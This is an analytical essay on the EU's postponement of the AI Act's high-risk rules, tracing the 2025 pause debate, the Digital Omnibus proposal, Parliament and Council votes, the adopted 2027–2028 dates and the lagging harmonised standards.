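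August ended without the decision Virkkunen had promised, and on 3 September Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had pushed it back further. One reason was the missing authorities, and the other was that the Commission's AI strategy for industrial sectors was late. A meeting of the European AI Board, which brings together the member states' representatives, moved from 18 September to 24 October.

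On 16 September, Mario Draghi renewed the pressure for a pause. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, had written an influential report on the EU's competitiveness a year earlier. In his speech, reproduced in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities. He wanted to pause only the next stage, the high-risk rules, "until we better understand the drawbacks".

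Draghi's call was narrower than the chief executives' because it left the GPAI rules alone. Kristersson wanted a pause because standards were unfinished, while Draghi wanted one because the law's drawbacks were not yet understood. This made Draghi's condition for ending a pause even vaguer than the Swedish one. Standards are either finished or unfinished, but people could disagree for years about whether they understood a law's drawbacks, which are hard to learn before anyone has had to follow the rules.

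On 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, answered questions from Parliament's civil liberties committee. "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act," he said, adding that this was "not on the table". His words did not rule out a delay to the high-risk rules alone, and Draghi had not asked for an overall moratorium. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, nevertheless took them to mean that the Commission was not considering a stop-the-clock at all.

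The next day's news supports the narrower reading. Virkkunen said she would like to keep the original timeline but that the standards had to be ready in time (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Meanwhile, the Commission was weighing whether to propose a stop-the-clock in November or December. CEN and CENELEC did not expect to deliver even the first standards in time, so her condition was almost certain not to be met.

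Denmark had by then taken over the presidency of the Council of the EU from Poland. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, had called in June for a general moratorium on new digital rules, which would not have affected the AI Act because it was already law. In September the Danes asked the other governments in a note how to respond to the late standards and which parts of the Act to simplify, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries asked for input on AI Act’s delays, simplification*. They also asked whether the delay justified a "pause". The member states were split, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

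At a round table on 22 September, several governments called for a suspension of the high-risk duties but said it should be "limited and targeted, as opposed to open-ended". This position was closer to Kokalari's than to Kristersson's.

By 10 October Stage Olsen was openly supporting a stop-the-clock. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she said, and asked what the point of the rules was if companies could not comply. Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* lists Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal among the other supporters but does not mention Sweden.

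To make up time, the technical boards of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" in mid-October to speed up the main AI standards, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Stieffatre wrote that Virkkunen still showed little inclination to reconsider the Act's dates.

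## The delay proposed in November 2025 and adopted in 2026

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, four and a half months after Regnier had said there would be no pause. The proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also included changes to other parts of the Act. Its text is in *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a file that Estonia's Government Office (Riigikantselei) sent to the country's ministries.

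### A start date that depended on the Commission

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start after it had formally decided that enough support for companies was available, six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I systems. If it made no decision, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

For example, a decision on 1 February 2027 would have started the Annex III duties on 1 August 2027 and the Annex I duties on 1 February 2028. After 2 June 2027, a decision could no longer have brought the Annex III date forward, because the final date was less than six months away.

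Harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines could all count as support, so the Commission could in principle have made the duties apply before any harmonised standard was available. A company hoping for the presumption of conformity had no guarantee that the relevant standard would be ready in time.

The Commission gave two main reasons for the delay. Standards and other guidance were late, and many member states had not yet named their supervisory authorities or the bodies that assess conformity. The Commission argued that keeping the August 2026 date in these conditions would make compliance much more expensive. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for MEPs, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The largest estimated saving, €222.75 million, came from separately lifting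 companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI.

EDRi and the other signatories of the July letter had asked for an impact assessment before any proposal. The Commission did not do one because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. That reasoning is hard to accept, because a fixed date and a conditional date are different options with different risks. The Commission proposed a conditional date, and Parliament and the Council later chose a fixed one.

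### How the proposal fits with the July refusal

The Commission had said in July that "there is no stop the clock", but less than five months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Its explanatory memorandum did not mention the July statement. Regnier's legal argument still held, since the Commission was asking the lawmakers to change the dates. The proposal also left the GPAI duties unchanged, so it was not the kind of "overall moratorium" that Volman had ruled out in September.

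The late standards cannot explain the Commission's change of position, because CEN and CENELEC had said since April that the standards would be late. The missing national authorities were newer evidence, since the deadline for naming them passed four weeks after the refusal. The Commission also cited its consultations, including a call for evidence that drew 513 responses by mid-October. According to Niestadt, several business representatives used it to ask for a new timeline, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one. The Commission had most likely never ruled out delaying the high-risk rules, as Virkkunen's promise of an August decision suggests.

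### Why the lawmakers fixed the dates

On 21 January 2026 Parliament appointed Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara as joint rapporteurs, as PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026) reports. The previous summer, Kokalari had supported pausing parts of the Act. The two rapporteurs agreed with the Commission that a delay was necessary because the standards, guidelines and authorities were behind schedule. But they rejected linking the delay to a Commission decision and put fixed dates in the law instead.

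The member states' ministers did the same in the position they agreed on 13 March. Both institutions worried that companies would not know when the rules would take effect, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

They chose the Commission's final dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and removed only the chance of an earlier start.

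Business groups disagreed on whether the rules should start on fixed dates. In the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025), Adam Ack warned companies that the duties might start before the final dates and leave them only six to twelve months to adapt. CCIA Europe, a lobby group that had asked for a pause in June 2025, also wanted fixed dates. SME United, which represents small firms, preferred to tie the dates to standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place.

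Fixed dates were the better choice. Six months was half the preparation time Virkkunen had suggested in July, and companies would have had to guess when the Commission would consider the support sufficient. The lawmakers gave up the chance to apply the rules sooner if the standards came early, but this was a small loss after so many missed deadlines.

The weakness of a fixed date is that it does not change if the standards are late again. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals of the amending law that the Commission should ensure that the supporting measures are ready "in due time", but recitals are not binding, and the Commission does not write the standards.

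### Votes and adoption

Parliament's committees and the full chamber each voted twice, in March on Parliament's negotiating position and in June on the final deal. Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* and *Artificial Intelligence Act* give the March figures. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) gives the result of the second committee vote, and Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the result of the full chamber's final vote.

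| 2026 | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Committees, negotiating position | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Full Parliament, negotiating position | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June | Committees, final deal | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | Full Parliament, final deal | 423 | 57 | 174 |

Parliament's negotiators reached the deal with Cyprus, which chaired the Council, in the early hours of 7 May. Both sides already backed the same dates for the high-risk duties, but they still had to settle other matters, such as how the Act should apply to products that have their own safety laws.

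Support in the full chamber fell by 146 votes between March and June, mostly because more members abstained. According to Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026), the Patriots for Europe, a right-wing group, refused to back the compromise, and the French members of the liberal and Socialist groups largely abstained. They probably did not object to the delay, since its dates were the same in both votes.

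In the final debate Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to European Parliament Research. McNamara said the amending law would extend some timelines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

The Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows. European Parliament Research gives the adoption date as 29 May, but the regulation's own footnote in the Official Journal of the European Union confirms 29 June for the Council and gives 16 June for Parliament. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

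The procedure took just over eight months, far longer than the sustainability delay, which had changed only dates. The Commission's AI Act proposal also changed the content of the law, so companies had no legal certainty until the last week of July about which rules would apply in August 2026.

### What changed and what stayed

| Duties | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
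| Most transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of AI systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. They get extra time to do this only for systems that were on the market before August 2026. The Commission had proposed six extra months and Parliament three, and the law gives four. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, points out that the other transparency duties started on time.

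The new prohibitions cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system meant for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Parliament wanted these bans, which the Commission had not proposed, and they make the amended Act stricter in this area than the original.

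The lawmakers loosened the rules for manufacturers as well as delaying them. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists the user or improves a product's performance does not count as one unless its failure could endanger health or safety.

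### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act because Annex III covers recruitment. A company selling it originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. The two-year delay that the chief executives requested in July 2025 would have moved the deadline to 2 August 2028. The Commission's proposal would have set it at six months after a decision by the Commission, and no later than 2 December 2027. The adopted law sets it at 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original deadline and eight months before the one the chief executives wanted.

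The company may have longer if its product is already on sale by then. The Act exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the duties began, until their design changes significantly. The lawmakers explained in the recitals that selling a single unit before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the company launches its software in November 2027 and does not change the design, it can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements. It will probably have to comply in full, including the conformity assessment, if it replaces the ranking method in March 2028.

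The delay therefore also exempts products launched during the extra sixteen months. This exemption could matter more to job applicants than the delay itself, although few software companies can go long without redesigning their products.

Other parts of the Act apply to the same product sooner. If the software includes a chatbot that interviews candidates, they have had to be told since 2 August 2026 that they are talking to a machine. If it runs on a large language model, the provider of that model has had GPAI duties since August 2025.

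### Reactions to the delay

The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise welcomed the proposal because it matched the confederation's view that rules must be workable before they apply. Ack still said the delay was "not a pause button for the business sector". He advised companies to classify their AI systems, assign responsibilities and set up documentation, logging and risk processes, all of which they could do without detailed standards.

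This was sensible advice, but it weakens the case for the delay because it suggests that companies could do much of the work without standards. The missing standards mattered more for questions such as how accurate a system must be.

Shortly before the Commission published the proposal, civil society groups had asked it to stop reopening the Act. BEUC, the consumer organisation, objected to the delay and argued that the changes went far beyond "targeted modification", Niestadt reports. One of the main disputes was about registration. A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk, even in an Annex III area such as recruitment, because the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The Act requires the provider to record this in an EU database, and the Commission wanted to drop that requirement. National authorities could still have asked for the provider's reasoning, but only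 if they knew the system existed.

The opponents won this point. The lawmakers kept the registration duty in a simpler form and, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, restored the rule that companies may use sensitive personal data to detect bias only when strictly necessary. They also kept a weaker version of the duty on staff knowledge of AI, which the Commission had wanted to shift to governments. The groups were still partly right in their earlier fear that a delay would bring cuts, as the changes for machinery show.

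The opponents lost on the delay itself. The Commission had argued that the proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would face the same requirements. But they would face them later, so a person rejected by a biased ranking tool in early 2027 does not have the protection that the Act had promised from August 2026. The best reply to the opponents is that this protection would have been weak in any country without an authority to enforce it, but that justifies a delay only until the authorities are in place.

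Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, also criticised the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls them "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gave itself more time.

She is largely right about the seller of recruitment software, which will face much the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. She is wrong about the machine builder, because lawmakers changed which rules apply to it. Her criticism also assumes that the rules themselves were the problem. If the problem was that companies had to follow them without standards, a delay was a suitable remedy, provided the standards arrive before it ends.

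### One standard by October 2026

The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, and as of 21 October the rest were still under development, according to European Parliament Research. That standard covers quality management, one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. The seller of recruitment software can use it to organise its work but is still waiting for the standards on accuracy and datasets, which matter more to the quality of the software's rankings.

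If companies need about a year with the finished standards, as Pouget and colleagues suggest, the standards for Annex III should have been ready by 2 December 2026, and those for Annex I need to be ready by August 2027. The lawmakers also want the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the product safety laws. These would build on harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet.

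A second delay would need another amending law. If that law took as long as the first, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027 for it to take effect before the Annex III duties begin. A short law that changed only the dates could take much less time.
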